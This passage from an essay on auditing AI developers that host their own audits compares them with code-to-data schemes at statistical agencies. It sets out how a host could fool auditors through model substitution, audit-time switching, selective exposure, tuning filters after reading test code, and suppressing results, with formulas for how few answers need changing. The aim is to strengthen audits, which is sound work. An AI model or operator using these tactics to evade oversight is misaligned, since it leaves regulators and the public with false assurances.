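# When the audited AI developer hosts its own audit: the limits of code-to-data precedents

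## Code-to-data research and the neutral custodian

Code-to-data research lets analysts study sensitive records without receiving them. The analyst writes a program and sends it to the custodian, the body that holds the records. The custodian runs the program on its own machines, checks the output and returns only the results it approves. Statistical agencies and research centres attached to public bodies have worked in roughly this way for about two decades, because social scientists want to study employment, tax and census records that confidentiality law stops the agencies from sharing. In 2023 OpenMined, a non-profit foundation that writes privacy software, proposed much the same procedure for artificial intelligence in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. Under its scheme, an outside auditor sends test code to a model or dataset that stays with the developer. The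 custodian is then also the party under audit, and whether the procedure is still reliable depends on what made it reliable when the custodian was a public body.

### One job, from application to release

The Research Data Centre of the German Federal Employment Agency (FDZ in German) publishes its manuals, so an outsider can follow how it handles a submitted job. The FDZ belongs to the agency's research arm, the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), and serves well over 1,000 users, according to FDZ-IAB's *Manuals for Remote Data Access and On-Site Use*. It offers a two per cent sample of German employment histories. The version that Antoni and Schmucker (2019) describe in *The Research Data Centre of the German Federal Employment Agency* covered about 1.9 million people from 1975 to 2017. An economist might use the sample to find out how long laid-off factory workers take to get back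 to their old wage.

The economist first applies to the FDZ, which accepts only labour-market research from independent scientific institutions and requires applicants to show that less restricted data would not be enough. Staff then check the request against the section of the German Social Code that governs outside access, which can take up to a month, according to FDZ-IAB's *On-site Use and Remote Data Access*. The economist's university and the FDZ then sign a use agreement. The project gets its own directory on the FDZ's servers, where the economist's programs can read the original data but not alter them.

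She now has permission to analyse a file that she cannot open. To write a program for it, she downloads test data, which have the same structure as the original but are useless for analysis. Following FDZ-IAB's *Basics*, she recreates the project directory on her office computer, puts the test file in it and gets the program running. Then she uploads the program unchanged.

The economist submits her code through a web application called JoSuA, usually in two passes. The first, which FDZ-IAB's *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission Application)* labels Internal Use, is for finding mistakes. The job starts automatically on the FDZ's servers, a script censors the output where necessary, and she can view the rest on her screen but may not download it, photograph it or copy it out. The FDZ also blocks some commands outright. Once the program works, she resubmits it in Publication mode, cut down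 to the results she means to publish. The software's product page, the University of Bonn's *JOSUA & Statsdirect.org*, summarizes the approach as "The code goes to the data". A custodian can write its own filters for incoming code and outgoing results, and the system logs every input and output with a time stamp, whether or not the job succeeds.

In the second pass, FDZ staff check the program and its output. They seldom delete figures by hand. If a results file could still expose a person or a firm, they withhold the file or the entire job, and the economist revises the program and tries again. She can download and publish whatever passes. Under the rules in FDZ-IAB's *Data use in the FDZ infrastructure*, a researcher who tries to reconstruct deleted values can lose access for up to two years, and the FDZ informs other research data centres. In severe cases, the whole university can lose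 access too. Users have found remote execution tiresome. Dummert, in *Access to confidential data*, lists unproductive waiting and being unable to see the data directly among its drawbacks, and the FDZ has begun to offer a remote desktop as an alternative.

American researchers more often go to the custodian in person. They work in the secure laboratories of the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), under rules set out in FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026). The terminals have no hard drive, the data and all computing stay on the Census Bureau's servers, and the network has no connection to the internet. Researchers may not take any unreviewed results out of the laboratory, including handwritten notes. They also need Special Sworn Status, for which the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* requires a background investigation and fingerprinting. Researchers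 with this status face the same penalties for disclosure as Bureau employees: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

The Bureau has also run researchers' code for them. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) describes a synthetic version of a large income survey, a file of artificial records that resembles the confidential one. Researchers wrote and debugged their programs on the synthetic file. The Bureau then ran the finished programs on the real file and released the output after a review about as strict as the one in the laboratories.

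### The Five Safes

Many custodians describe these controls with a framework called the Five Safes. Britain's Office for National Statistics drew up the first version in 2003 with four headings, and had added the fifth, data, by 2008, as Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, recount. Each heading stands for a question that the custodian has to answer before it lets anyone in:

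- Safe projects: is this a lawful and appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: can the custodian trust these users to handle the data properly?
- Safe settings: does the room or computer system prevent unauthorised use?
- Safe data: do the data contain enough detail for the project, and no more than it needs?
- Safe outputs: could the results give away something about a person or a firm?

Green and Ritchie insist that these are scales, not pass/fail tests. A file that anyone can download is protected only by anonymisation, which removes much of what makes it interesting. In a secure facility, the custodian controls the users, the room and the outputs, so it needs to remove little more than names and other direct identifiers. The practical case for sending code to data is that analysts can work on far richer material than any custodian could release.

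### Who has to trust whom

A threat model is a statement of who might misbehave, who is trusted, and what is protected. In the Five Safes, the custodian is trusted to be honest and competent. The researcher might leak records or work out whom a record describes, through malice or carelessness, and a reader of the published results might do the same. The goal is confidentiality, meaning that nobody outside learns anything about an identifiable person or business in the file.

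None of the five questions concerns whether the custodian ran the program on the right file. The Australian Computer Society once proposed a further heading, "safe organisations", to cover whether an organisation has agreed procedures and follows them. That heading could have applied to the custodian, but Green and Ritchie thought it unnecessary, arguing that most bodies already deal with the matter under "safe people", where they ask what training or assurances will make users, rather than the custodian, behave.

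Researchers take a good deal on trust. When an economist uses the remote desktop at the German centre, FDZ-IAB, the centre may mask the sensitive variables that appear on her screen. It assures users that the results it later checks and releases always rest on the unmodified variables. An economist working this way has only the centre's word for which version of the data produced her numbers. That seems reasonable to accept for employment statistics, for reasons that have little to do with software.

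One of them is law. The IAB has a statutory mandate to conduct labour-market research, and Antoni and Schmucker report that its freedom of research and publication is guaranteed, although it is part of the employment agency. The Social Code sets out what it may do with the data, and the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs supervises the data centre. In the United States, the Trust Regulation took effect in December 2024 and covers 16 recognised statistical agencies and units. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) summarises its requirements. A statistical agency must stay separate from its parent department's law-enforcement, policymaking and administrative work. Only the agency may authorise access to its confidential data, and it must log who accessed them and when. Staff of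 the parent department generally may not comment on the agency's data before the official release. Inspectors general must check compliance at least every three years, with the first reviews due on or after 10 December 2026.

Another reason is that the custodian usually has no stake in the answer, though it does have other interests. The Census Bureau swears in outside researchers, in the words of the FSRDC handbook, "to further its agenda", and projects that use its data must benefit its own data programmes. The Bureau therefore wants a project to be useful, but it has much less reason to care whether laid-off workers recover their wages in five years or in ten. The German agency is a harder case, since its records include people on its own employment programmes and a researcher may well conclude that one of those programmes does not work. Neutrality there depends more on the institute's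 independence.

Two other things help, though neither seems to have been designed to protect against a dishonest host. First, the FDZ supplies standardised datasets to all users, its own staff publish research from the same data, and users write up the errors they find. A custodian who altered the file for one economist would soon have to explain why her results disagreed with everyone else's. Second, a statistical agency depends on the cooperation of the people it surveys. The Census Bureau expects that even an accidental leak of confidential records would make people less willing to respond, so it shares its respondents' interest in confidentiality.

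### Sending code to a model

An AI developer that hosts an audit holds a different kind of asset, a trained model. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the supporting code can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, and a developer may keep many checkpoints of a model it sells under one name. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while it processes an input. An API, or application programming interface, lets an outside program send requests to a system and get answers back without access to the system's internals.

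An auditor with black-box access can only choose inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as weights and activations. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare black-box auditing to crash-testing a car, and white-box auditing to inspecting every component as well. They think black-box access is enough in many cases because it shows how the finished product behaves. Some work needs the internals, especially interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it.

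The last term is the cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and with a sound procedure nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a checkpoint without revealing the weights, and anyone who is later allowed to hash a file can check whether it is that checkpoint. A match does not show that the checkpoint is the model its customers use.

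Developers rarely want to hand weights to an auditor. Cen and colleagues mention the fear that a leak would erode a competitive advantage, even where the auditor receives the model privately, and OpenMined adds that a confidentiality agreement is almost impossible to enforce once the information is out. That rules out open release for most commercial systems. An on-site audit, modelled on the American data centres, keeps the assets in the building and lets the auditor ask nearly anything, but it scales badly because someone has to travel and someone has to host. An API is cheap and can serve many auditors at once, but it supports only the kinds of query the developer built it to handle, so each new kind means more work for the developer's engineers.

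OpenMined's remote server is meant to give auditors the freedom of the site visit at roughly the cost of the API. Its tutorial uses a log of prompts and replies from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The owner starts a server and loads two files, the real log and a mock one with the same columns but invented values. The auditor opens an account, downloads the mock log, writes a function that scores the replies for toxicity, and submits it. The owner reads the code, runs it on the real log, checks the result and deposits it on the server, where the auditor collects it. If the owner has objections, the two discuss them and the auditor revises the code. Nearly every step has a close counterpart in JoSuA.

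*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot of a version of this approach at the French video platform Dailymotion, whose recommendation algorithm outside researchers wanted to study. The company loaded data that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it, and gave the researchers mock data to work with. The researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm favours sexually suggestive videos, and sent their code with an explanation. After the company had reviewed and run the code, the researchers reported that the algorithm does not disproportionately amplify such videos. Because they never saw the underlying data, neither side needed the extensive legal review that such access would normally involve.

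The arrangement appeals to both parties. The developer keeps its weights and logs and releases one approved answer at a time. The auditor can write the test instead of choosing from a preset list, and can work remotely. With suitable extensions, the auditor could also run interpretability code on a model's activations, which would provide white-box access without possession of the weights. However, the developer has more control than confidentiality requires. In OpenMined's deployments up to the time Beers and Toner wrote, the owner could refuse any question.

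OpenMined acknowledges that in its simplest setup the auditor never sees the assets and so has to trust that the owner has not faked or swapped them. The foundation had sketched, but not yet described in detail, more elaborate setups that would add ways to verify this. An economist at the FDZ makes the same assumption about the employment records, but the FDZ is seldom the subject of the study.

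## What changes when the host is the party under audit

A developer that hosts an audit of its own model is also the subject of the study, which adds a second trust problem to the usual one. A statistical agency worries about what an analyst might leak. That risk remains in a self-hosted audit, but the auditor also has to suspect the host and ask whether the results are true. Controls designed to prevent leaks do little to address this second problem, and several of them give the host a way to influence the results.

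### From leaks to false answers

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) name two ways an operator can fail the party it runs a computer for. It can breach privacy, since it may be able to see everything the machine processes. It can also breach what the paper calls veracity, by pretending to run the requested program on the requested data, running something else, and sending back false results. The Five Safes cover privacy but not veracity.

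AI auditing has inherited much of this outlook. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside evaluators should have remote access to a model's internals, and they describe twelve scenarios in which such an evaluation could go wrong. These include amateur hackers breaking in, a foreign government stealing the weights, a careless evaluator storing a password insecurely, and a disgruntled contractor leaking secrets. None of the twelve involves the developer deceiving the evaluator. Yet the paper later recommends checking a model's cryptographic hash before the test, in case a remote party substitutes a "less complex or sanitized model", and the developer has the most obvious motive to do that.

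Researchers who design cryptographic audits start from the opposite suspicion, that the audited party may cheat. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) models the provider as an adversary that would rather change some of its answers than fix its system. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) treats the audited party as untrusted and assumes that the auditor follows the rules but may try to learn more than it should. A self-hosted audit has to guard against both the developer and the auditor, and a measure that protects one can put the other at a disadvantage. For example, a complete log of the auditor's queries protects the developer against theft but also shows the developer what is being tested.

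### Six guarantees

An auditor who cannot assume a neutral host needs assurance on six points:

- Identity: the model that produced the results is the one the audit is about, which is normally the one in use.
- Completeness: the developer has not kept back anything that would change the conclusion, such as an unfiltered version or an unfavourable log.
- Faithful execution: the auditor's code ran as written, on the inputs the auditor chose, and the results came back unaltered.
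- Secrecy of tests: the developer could not learn the questions in time to prepare for them, or recognise them as they arrived.
- Currency: the finding still holds after the developer updates the system.
- Freedom to report: the auditor can publish an unwelcome finding without the developer's permission.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by who could have altered it undetected, and warns that even unalterable evidence may cover less than it seems to. In its example, a service observed 3,413 public web addresses and recorded a hash of what each returned. For 74 of them, the service stopped reading at exactly its size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of such a file is correct, and a signature on it would be valid, but both cover only the part that the service read. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state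 whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the observer left out and why.

Technical proposals usually provide only some of the six. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety tests inside protected hardware, has six security goals of its own. The hardware would report hashes of the model's weights and code, which helps with identity, and would tie each result to an approved version of the audit, which helps with faithful execution. It would keep the test data confidential. It would also let users check afterwards that the model answering them is the audited one, which would reveal an unannounced change. None of the goals concerns completeness or freedom to report, and it is hard to see how hardware could provide either. Its reports would cover only the programs it ran, so they would omit any model the developer never loaded onto it.

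Audit findings about an AI product can go out of date quickly, a problem statisticians hardly face when they study a fixed dataset, such as an employment file that ends in 2017. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. Even if the checkpoint stays the same, the developer can relax a filter, switch on a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model, and any of these changes can alter the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. They propose that each finding state the model version and safety settings it depends on, and lapse when those change.

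### The same controls in the auditee's hands

What changes in a self-hosted audit is who operates the controls, and what that party would like the answer to be.

| Control | Its use at a statistical agency | What it becomes in the auditee's hands | Guarantee at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project approval | Keeps out unlawful or unsuitable uses | A veto on what the auditor may ask | Completeness |
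| Vetting of users | Keeps out people who might leak records | A say in who audits, and who comes back | Freedom to report |
| Dummy data | Lets analysts write programs without seeing records | A sketch of the system that may leave parts out | Completeness |
| Code review and query logging | Catches attempts to identify people | Advance sight of the test | Secrecy of tests |
| Custodian runs the code | Keeps the records in the building | Numbers the auditor cannot check | Identity, faithful execution |
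| Output checking | Holds back results that could expose a person or firm | A chance to delay or suppress a finding | Freedom to report |
| One standard file for all users | Lets others repeat the analysis | A system the developer can change the next day | Currency |

Project approval in statistics restricts researchers less than the term suggests. Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide for data services, had evidence of only two cases in which researchers asked to release results from outside their approved project, both in plainly different subject areas. They doubt that a checker could successfully object if a study of low pay extended to housing or commuting. An auditor needs at least as much freedom, because useful questions often arise from the first results. In OpenMined's scheme, however, the developer can refuse those follow-up questions.

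Output checking depends even more on the checker's interests. Green and colleagues advise data services to look only for results that could identify someone, and not to judge the quality of the statistics. A checker who spots an error can mention it, but the researcher decides what to publish. Written rules exist for almost every kind of statistical output, so the checker doesn't have to rely on personal judgment. AI auditing has no settled equivalent, and deciding what to withhold is harder. If an auditor finds that a model writes working attack code, publishing the details may be dangerous, and it would also hurt the developer's sales. A developer's employee who withholds them may be acting in good faith, but the auditor has no easy way to tell.

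A less obvious problem with dummy data is that the auditor learns from them what there is to ask about. If the dummy log has no column showing which replies a safety filter blocked, the auditor may never think to request one. Economists run less risk of this because they have published manuals to consult.

Code review shows the developer the test questions, which may then leak into its training data even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. A log of queries can do similar damage during the audit. Godinot and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the terms Japanese regulators typed into its public advertising library, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found.

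### Substitution, selective exposure and honest error

Model substitution means giving the auditor a different model, version or configuration from the one the audit concerns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of paid access to language models, counts a smaller model from the same family as a substitute, along with a model from another family and a fine-tuned variant, meaning one that has had some further training. The definition covers providers who make the switch unintentionally. Substitution can also be partial. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses the word dilution for a provider that swaps the model on only a fraction ε of requests. The answers then follow the mixture

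Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where P is the distribution of answers from the advertised model and R the distribution from the substitute. With ε at 0 the service is honest, and with ε at 1 the substitution is total.

This research mostly concerns a provider that saves money by giving customers a cheaper model. A host under audit has the opposite incentive, to give the auditor a better-behaved model and customers the usual one. If the host does this only when it recognises an audit query, the practice is audit-time switching. *API-TAIL* (2026), a proposed method for detecting substitution, in effect treats the dishonest provider as substituting at random, with a fixed probability for each request. This understates what a host under audit can do, because a host that has read the test can replace just the answers that would count against it. Godinot and colleagues calculate that a provider can hide one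 percentage point of unequal treatment between two groups of 200 by changing two answers.

In selective exposure, the developer shows the auditor only genuine material, such as a real model or real logs, but chooses it to give a misleading picture of the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe a common form as portfolio blindness. An audit may correctly find the flagship product well controlled while missing a riskier checkpoint, customer-specific variant or internal tool. This can happen without anyone planning it, because auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to examine.

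An engineer can also cause either problem by mistake, by connecting the auditor to a test build or leaving one region out of the exported logs. The auditor's conclusion is then just as wrong as if the engineer had done it deliberately. The difference comes afterwards, when an honest developer will usually correct the mistake once someone points it out, while a dishonest one will look for a better way to hide the deception.

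### One probe and three components

Suppose a developer has a deployed checkpoint, a related checkpoint that it trained to be more cautious, and a separate filter that blocks harmful answers. The consumer product uses the deployed checkpoint with the filter, but some business customers get that checkpoint without it. An auditor wants to know how often the deployed model helps people break into computers, and sends a probe, a program that makes 1,000 requests for such help and counts the harmful answers.

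In this invented case, the deployed checkpoint on its own gives 120 harmful answers and the sibling gives 20. The filter stops three quarters of them. The host has several options.

| What the host does | Harmful answers returned | Does it require a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the deployed checkpoint without the filter | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | No |
| Runs it with the filter and describes the result as the consumer product's | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | No |
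| Refuses 200 of the requests as too dangerous, then runs the rest without the filter | 40 of 800 (5%) | No |
| Offers the sibling, correctly labelled, as a recent model from the same family | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | No |
| Runs the sibling and labels it the deployed checkpoint | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | Yes, about the model |
| Runs the deployed checkpoint and edits the count | Whatever the host likes | Yes, about the number |

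Only the last row contains an invented number. The two rows for the sibling show the same count from the same computation and differ only in the label. The first is selective exposure and the second is substitution. In the row with the refused requests, 80 of the deployed checkpoint's 120 failures happened to be among the 200 requests the host refused. Even if the host had a sound security reason for refusing them, the reported failure rate would still drop by more than half.

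The host could also adjust the filter after reading the auditor's code so that it blocks all 1,000 requests. The count would then be accurate at zero, and rerunning the probe would give the same result. Customers who worded their requests differently would still get the same harmful answers as before. The host would not have to lie unless the auditor asked whether anything had changed between the code review and the run.

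A host gains less by repeating the probe. Language models usually vary their answers from run to run, so a host could run the probe ten times and return the lowest count. If every request had the same 12 per cent chance of a harmful answer, the lowest of the ten counts would be around 104, compared with an average of 120. A host gains more by choosing among models than among runs. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading laboratory tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer.

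Finally, the host can run everything properly, look at the 120 and decline to release it. The host would not have lied, and the auditor could publish only the refusal.

### Why white-box access does not settle it

Access to a model's internals could help evaluators get around these tricks, and Tlaie and Farrell make a good case for it. They argue that because a model can behave differently from one deployment to the next, and the developer controls the deployment settings, evaluators should look for harmful abilities in the model's internal workings, where the settings matter less. This argument holds as long as the internals that evaluators examine belong to the right model.

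Suppose the auditor's probe also collects activations, to judge whether the model recognises a request as harmful. The probe runs on the developer's machines, and the auditor receives the activations as a file of numbers. If the host ran the sibling model instead of the deployed one, the file contains the sibling's real activations. These are consistent with one another and with the sibling's answers, so the auditor will probably find nothing wrong without a trusted reference, meaning a copy or endpoint of the deployed model that the auditor knows to be genuine. Asking for activations is still some safeguard, because a host would find it much harder to invent a consistent set of them than to change a count, but a host that runs a different model doesn't have to invent them.

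Ghanem and Al-Bander score access and evidence separately. On their evidence scale, from 0 to 3, white-box access gets a 1 if neither secure hardware nor a cryptographic check authenticates the material. A provider's own logs get the same grade, because the provider could have rewritten them. An independent auditor cannot make up for weak evidence, since an audit's overall grade is the lowest of its scores for the auditor's independence, the separation between the two sides' technology, and the evidence. An audit by a regulator-appointed auditor gets a 0 if the auditor relies on the auditee's own model and on the audited system's self-reported logs.

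An auditor who could take the weights away could run the probe in private and know that the code ran as written. They would still have to establish that the weights match the model customers use, and find out what else the developer has.

### Is the suspicion fair?

A developer that lies to an auditor may face legal action and lose its customers' trust, and it has to rely on every employee who knows to keep quiet, so there is good reason to expect crude fraud to be rare. But the penalties are for false statements, and four of the six options in the table involve none. Deterrence also depends on the chance of discovery, which may be small, since in some settings manipulation is provably undetectable from the answers alone. The auditor can make better use of the developer's fear of lying by asking for written answers to specific questions: which checkpoint ran, with which filter, which other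 versions customers use, and whether anyone changed the system after seeing the code. A developer that had been content to leave something out must then disclose it, refuse to answer or lie in writing. If it refuses without good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as they do in other fields.

An auditor needs most of the same checks to catch honest mistakes as to catch fraud. Comparing the hash of the tested model with the hash of the deployed one will catch an engineer's slip as well as a deliberate swap. But honest mistakes are probably much more common, and a procedure that treats every developer as a cheat could be expensive and unpleasant, so the auditor should take the frequency of error into account when interpreting a mismatch. If an honest provider runs the right model on different hardware, or rounds its numbers differently, its answers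 may differ slightly from those of the auditor's reference copy. *API-TAIL* therefore requires a detection method to flag each honest endpoint no more than 10 per cent of the time. Even that rate is far too high to justify an accusation based on one test, so it is better to treat a mismatch as a reason to ask for an explanation.

Developers also have sound reasons for keeping their weights on their own servers. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two leading companies, and a stolen model works without the safeguards its developer put around it. The six guarantees let the developer keep its weights but require it to give up some powers that come with hosting, such as reading the test questions or deciding alone which checkpoint to load. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that protect the developer's secrets and also stop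 the developer from observing or influencing the tests. The power to switch off the machine is harder to remove. In the system that Trask and colleagues built, whichever party launches the protected machine keeps that power, even though it gets no special view of what happens inside.

Statistical agencies are not neutral either, which somewhat weakens the contrast with AI developers. Green and colleagues report that government departments can be sensitive about results, or about what a paper says of their activities. Some bodies that supply data ask to see findings before release, and some may want the right to refuse them. Their guide advises data services to keep that role advisory as far as possible, agree a deadline for it, and ask what the supplier is checking for. If the answer is confidentiality, the service should ask where its own checks fall short. This advice assumes that a data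 service stands between the researcher and the department and can argue with both. In a self-hosted audit, the developer supplies the model, runs the code, checks the output and is exposed to any bad publicity, so an auditor who disputes a refusal has to take it up with the company that refused.

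## Mathematical results on audits the host can manipulate

A host that recognises an audit can often pass it by changing very few answers. Researchers have worked out how few, and what an auditor would need to detect the changes. Most of their proofs concern fairness audits of classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, such as loan applications to accept or reject. These audits are easy to analyse mathematically because they compare one number with a pass mark. Audits of language models are more complicated, and some of the results apply to them better than others.

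### How few answers a host has to change

The number is usually the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Write h(X) = 1 when the model accepts applicant X, and let A record which of the two groups the applicant belongs to. The gap is then

d = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0).

A lender that accepts 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women has a gap of 0.10. The auditor estimates the gap from a sample of applicants, and the lender passes if the size of the estimated gap is no more than a tolerance, ε.

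Suppose the lender would fail. Flipping one answer moves the acceptance rate of that applicant's group by one divided by the size of the group, so a flip does most in the smaller group. From this, Godinot and colleagues derive, in their 2026 paper, a minimum for the number m of answers the host must flip:

m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min, rounded up,

where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit. In an audit of 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a host that is 0.01 over the tolerance needs 0.01 × 200 = 2 flips. A host that is 0.10 over needs 20. If only 40 of the 400 applicants came from the smaller group, four flips could hide the same 0.10, so an auditor who samples a small minority in proportion to its numbers makes cheating easier.

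The auditor's main defence is to plant canaries, queries whose answers it already knows, perhaps because it has put them to the public service through an ordinary account. A host that alters the answer to a canary gives itself away. With k canaries among n queries, m altered answers, and a probability q that the host fails to recognise a canary, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

With 20 canaries that the host cannot recognise (q = 1), the auditor has about a 10 per cent chance of catching a host that flips two answers in 400 (1 − 0.995^20). If the host has to flip 40, the chance rises to about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20). Reaching 88 per cent against two flips would require about 420 canaries under the same formula, more than the audit's 400 queries. Making the host change more answers is therefore more promising than adding canaries.

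### One source is not enough

An auditor with no canaries or other outside information is in a much worse position. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who sees everything through one interface that the host controls cannot detect any manipulation that meets the pass mark.

The proof assumes that the host knows the queries and the measure, so it can look for a set of answers that would pass. If no such set exists, every company would fail the audit, including honest ones, and the audit is useless. If one exists, the host returns it, and a fair model could have returned exactly the same answers. Sending more queries through the same interface does not help as long as the host recognises them.

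A second source that the host doesn't control does help, even if it is a poor one. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model gave women favourable predictions at 24 per cent of the rate for men, and the pass mark was 80 per cent. The simulated host made its audit interface appear to comply by changing about 32 per cent of the women's unfavourable answers to favourable ones. The auditor then compared some of the interface's answers with what ordinary users saw. The user-facing page did not record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2 per cent of the time. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for this comparison, it caught the manipulation 70 per cent of the time. When it used about 340, it caught the manipulation essentially every time.

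Some mismatches will occur without manipulation because the guesses are sometimes wrong, so the auditor checks whether there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain. The auditor must therefore find out the error rate independently. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the host supplies it, the host can overstate it until its own manipulation looks like ordinary noise. The same problem is likely if an auditor accepts a developer's own estimate of how much a language model's answers normally vary, since even unmanipulated answers vary a little with hardware and rounding.

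Billing audits also need an outside reference. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that an auditor needs a baseline from the unmanipulated model to catch a provider that misreports how much text it processed.

### What the auditor knows beforehand

An auditor usually has some idea of what honest answers would look like. It may have trained its own model on a public dataset, or know how accurate good models are at the task. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) represent this knowledge as the set of models the auditor would find believable. They prove that the knowledge doesn't help the auditor if the host has it too. At least one believable model must be fair, since otherwise the auditor could judge the host unfair without asking it anything. A host that knows the set can pick such a model and give that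 model's answers.

The auditor can do better with a private set of cases whose correct answers it knows. It counts how often the host's answers are wrong, and suspects manipulation if there are more errors than a competent model would make. This works less well on hard tasks, because even an unmanipulated model makes many mistakes and a host can hide false answers among them. In experiments on census records and photographs of celebrities, simulated hosts hid differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then varied the auditor's set from 100 to 5,000 cases. When the task was to recognise a smile, which models do well, the difference a host could hide fell towards zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three settings, a host could still hide some of the difference.

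Under the paper's assumptions, private data gives the auditor no chance of detecting manipulation if the correct answers themselves show no gap between the groups. In that case, a host that moves its answers towards parity also moves them towards what the auditor expects to see.

These results assume that the host receives all the queries at once and can tell that they are an audit. This is a worst case for an auditor who tests a website through ordinary accounts, but it is close to normal practice when an auditor submits a finished program to a developer for review. The developer also has access to any public benchmark the auditor uses.

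A host can also answer truthfully during the audit and switch models afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a host that does this but must give the same answers if the auditor repeats a question. How much the new model can differ from the old one on other questions depends on its capacity, roughly its ability to fit any pattern of answers, including a random one.

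For a type of model that can fit every pattern, the range of parity gaps still open to the host after the audit is

2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 0 audited).

The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so its range has a width of 2 before the audit. An audit that covers a tenth of each group reduces that width only to 1.8. The formula does not depend on which people the auditor chose, so no method of choosing queries can do better than a random draw.

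Real models fall short of that extreme. The 2024 paper reports tests of 500 configurations of four kinds of model, from simple linear ones to large collections of decision trees, on three tabular datasets, with a tenth of the data audited each time. The room for manipulation grew with capacity, and on two of the three datasets it came close to the maximum of 2. Choosing the most manipulable version of a model instead of the most accurate one lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most cases. But on the two larger datasets, the most accurate versions had fairly low capacity and were easy to audit, so an honest company would probably end up with an auditable model without trying. A dishonest company could choose a more manipulable model and lose little accuracy.

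In the opinion piece *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) expect the large models behind the current AI boom to be among the hard cases. They also warn that each fact an auditor takes from the company, such as the type of model it uses, is another thing the company can lie about. They want outside checks on these disclosures, such as a legal right to inspect data on the company's servers.

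### The bouncer problem

If answers alone are so easy to doctor, the auditor might also ask for reasons. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the host to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but tells them it's their shoes. Someone told she was refused for her white shoes can check that she is wearing them, but she cannot check whether he refuses everyone in white shoes.

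A dishonest host can automate false explanations of its decisions. It makes each decision with its real, discriminatory model. Then it builds a second, non-discriminatory model that gives the same answer for that person, and presents an explanation of the second model as the reason for the decision. This is easy when the answer is yes or no, because half of all non-discriminatory models agree with any given decision. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect the deception from a single explanation.

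Comparing several explanations can expose a false one. If one person is refused entry for wearing white shoes and another person in white shoes is let in, the shoes were not the reason. The paper calls two people an incoherent pair if they match on every legitimate feature but get different decisions. Any discriminatory classifier produces at least one such pair, but finding it can take a long time. The researchers trained neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers, then tested whether changing customers' sensitive details changed the credit decision. Changing all four sensitive features at once altered 4.25 per cent of decisions, while changing only the one for sex and marital status altered 0.27 per cent. They estimated that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second for 99 per cent confidence.

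The theorem is about explanations of classifiers, but activations supplied by the host have a similar weakness, since the auditor cannot tell which model they came from. Looking for incoherent pairs would not help there, because it only catches a host that invents a new explanation for each person. A host that runs one better-behaved model for the whole audit produces no incoherent pairs.

Access to a model's real internals would help an auditor. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers a model that misbehaves only on rare inputs. If one test prompt in 1,000 triggers the misbehaviour, an auditor who can see only the answers needs 2,996 random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of finding one that does. Srivastava also shows that an auditor who can read the model's internals may estimate the risk without having to find a triggering prompt. That proof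 assumes that the auditor is reading the right model, knows how accurate its reading is, and has samples of real use. In a self-hosted audit, the host would supply both the model and the samples.

### Hiding the questions

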